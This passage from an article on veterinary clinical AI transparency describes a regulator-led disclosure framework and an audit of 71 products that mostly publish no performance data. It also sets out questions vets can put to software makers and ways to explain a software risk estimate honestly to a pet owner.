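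The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), which regulates British vets, has gone into more detail. It leads the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance with Digital Practice, which sells communications software to practices. Over 18 months, vets, developers, insurers, animal owners and others drafted a framework of 23 principles. According to Vet Times (2026), the framework sets out what makers should disclose and why each item matters, and covers human oversight, the use of data, and owners' choice and consent. A survey to refine the draft closed on 6 July 2026. The alliance presents the framework as best-practice guidance, so a maker that ignored the final version might lose customers but would not be breaking the law.

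Radiologists have demanded the most from developers. In 2025 the American and European colleges of veterinary radiology called for developers to be transparent and for a vet, preferably a specialist, to stay in charge of interpreting the output, in a joint position statement. Brundage quotes an earlier paper by Joslyn and Alexander, who reported that no radiology algorithm then available to vets had peer-reviewed evidence of clinical efficacy or published specifications and performance figures.

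### What makers disclose now

To see how much has changed, Brundage searched conference exhibitor lists, business databases, app stores and the web in November 2025 for clinical AI products on sale to vets in North America, and found 71. He saved a copy of every maker's website and checked it against 25 items adapted from human medicine, such as the size of the training data, the use of an independent test set and known ways the product fails. A claim of "98% accuracy" counted only if the maker supported it, for example with a sample size or a citation.

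For 45 of the 71 products, the maker disclosed none of the 25 items. The average score was 6.4%.

| | Image readers (19) | Language-based tools (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed evidence or accuracy figures | 36.8% | 2.1% |
| Independent test set | 26.3% | 2.1% |
| Confidence intervals | 15.8% | 0% |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the animals in the data | 0% | 2.1% |

The 2.1% is one product in a group of 47, so only one maker out of 71 disclosed what kinds of animals its data came from, and that maker doesn't sell an image reader. A vet examining an elderly Persian cat can't look up whether any of the 19 image readers was trained on images of such cats.

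The figures for image readers are better than Joslyn and Alexander's, but Brundage warns that they can make a product look better than it is. A maker may cite a good study of one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, while selling software that reports dozens of findings, even though the study didn't test the others.

The audit has limits. Brundage did all the scoring himself, although he got nearly the same results when he rescored 14 products a week later. He also looked only at what makers publish. Some may share good data with customers who request it, which is one reason for a clinician to ask.

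Brundage writes that clinicians can use a recommendation ethically only if they understand the reasoning behind it, but only one of the 25 items on his own checklist covers explanations, such as heat maps or citations. A maker could answer nearly all the others for a model that nobody understands.

### Questions any maker can answer

The table shows what useful answers might look like for the kidney software. The answers are invented.

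| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | Cats aged 7 or over that a vet already suspects of kidney disease. Not for screening healthy cats. |
| Which animals did you train it on? | 8,000 cats from 40 general practices, 2019 to 2024, including 310 Persians. |
| How did it do on cats from other clinics? | It detected 900 of 1,000 cats with the disease, and 26 of 50 Persians. |
| What did it use for this cat, and what was missing? | Creatinine and age. There was no urine result, so the software filled in a typical one. |
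| How uncertain is the result? | Of 100 test cats with outputs near 70%, 70 had the disease. |
| What has changed? | Version 3.2 replaced 3.1 on 1 May. We retrained the model and will give 30 days' notice of the next version. |

A maker can answer these questions without understanding its own network or revealing a trade secret that would help a competitor much. If it can't answer them, it either hasn't done the testing or hasn't kept records of it.

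It helps to ask for numbers of animals as well as percentages. The software in the table detected 90% of the diseased cats overall. It detected 874 of 950 (92%) when Persians were excluded, but only 26 of the 50 Persians (52%). With so few Persians, the true figure for them could be anywhere from about 39% to 65%. Even at 65%, the software would miss about a third of diseased Persians, which is a reason not to reassure a Persian's owner on the basis of a low result.

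The same applies to uncertainty. If 70 of 100 cats with outputs near 70% had the disease, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%. If the maker had followed only ten such cats and seven had it, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 89%, but the maker could advertise in either case that an output of 70% means a 70% chance of disease.

Software should show missing inputs on screen next to the result, as FDA recommends for software used in human medicine. If a vet can see that a urine result was estimated, they can take a sample; otherwise, they may explain the estimate to the owner as if it were a finding.

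A maker can easily promise in a contract to give notice of changes, and a practice can easily check that it does. The practice could keep the records of 50 past patients whose diagnoses it knows, and run them through the software again after every update. If an update changes the recommendation for one patient in 20, the chance that at least one of the 50 recommendations changes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the maker allows a trial before purchase, the practice could also use these records to get a rough idea of how well the software does on its own patients.

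Makers of language-model assistants can also tell the vet which documents the software gave the model before it answered, and show her the source passage for each claim. They can keep her on one version of the model, or at least tell her when they change it.

### Questions a maker can answer in part

A vet can ask which inputs contributed most to this cat's 70%. The maker of a black box can produce a list, but the list is of little use on its own. She should also ask which method produced it, which reference cats the method compares her patient with, and what share of the output the listed inputs account for, since ten inputs out of 2,000 may account for very little.

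With almost no effort, the software can replace the listed inputs with typical values, run the model again and show the vet the new output beside the list. If the risk falls from 70% to 15%, the list contains most of what mattered. If it falls only to 65%, either the listed inputs aren't the main reasons or other inputs can stand in for them.

Checking stability takes more work, because the maker has to train the model several times. Suppose the maker trains 20 versions that perform equally well, and creatinine is among the top five inputs for this cat in 19 of them and weight loss is in six. The vet can then take creatinine's place on the list seriously and disregard that of weight loss. Few vets would want these figures for every patient, but a maker could publish them for a hundred test cats. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness, since a heat map that always coloured the middle of the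 film would also be stable.

A maker can also let vets test a specific doubt by changing an input and looking at the new output.

No maker can promise that the list shows how the model will handle the next cat. If a salesperson claims that it does, the vet could ask for the tests that support the claim.

### The question a maker of a large black box can't answer

The vet may want the model's complete reasoning in a form she can read. The maker of a points score can give her that on one page, but the maker of a large network can't, even if it discloses everything.

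The veterinarian can tell which kind of maker she is dealing with by trying to calculate the 70% herself from the explanation and this cat's results. If she can, the maker has given her the model's reasoning rather than a summary. A maker may well label its software "fully explainable" even if it supplies only a summary.

The BVA wants tools with easily understood processes, and therefore readable models, at least if "processes" includes the calculation. That may be reasonable for blood results, but for radiographs it would rule out almost every tool on sale.

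The milder of Rudin's two proposals is a more useful demand. Under it, makers would report how well a readable model did on the same task. If a four-point score detects 89% of sick cats and the network detects 90%, the vet can reasonably ask why she should pay for the network. If the score detects only 60%, she knows that using a model she can't read would detect another 30% of sick cats.

### What to tell the cat's owner

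The owner asks why the computer thinks his cat has kidney disease. The vet has a creatinine of 230, dilute urine, and a chart on which creatinine has the longest bar. She could truthfully tell him something like this:

"Her blood has too much of a waste product that the kidneys should clear, and her urine is weaker than it should be, so I suspect a kidney problem. The software used the same results and put the chance of one at about 70%. It lists the blood test as the main factor, but I can't see exactly how it got that number. I'd like to scan her kidneys and repeat the blood test before we change her diet."

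Most of this is about the cat, and the vet can show the owner the laboratory report. She tells him that the software used the same results, so that he doesn't mistake its output for a second opinion. She tells him what reason the software displays, without vouching for it. She avoids the shorter explanation, "the computer picked it up from her creatinine", because she doesn't know whether it's true.

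If the owner asks how often the software is right, the vet's answer depends on what the maker has published. If it has published figures like those in the table, she can tell him that about seven of every ten cats given a number like this one had the disease. For most products now on sale, she would have to say that the company hasn't published any figures for cats like his, and that she is giving the number little weight.

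If the scan then shows small, misshapen kidneys and the second creatinine result is as high as the first, the vet can use the scan and blood tests to explain to the owner why she thinks his cat has kidney disease. She doesn't need to mention the software unless he asks what part it played. He might still ask why it gave a figure of 70% and not 60%. She can tell him that she doesn't know, and that the diet would be the same as long as both figures are above her cut-off for treatment.
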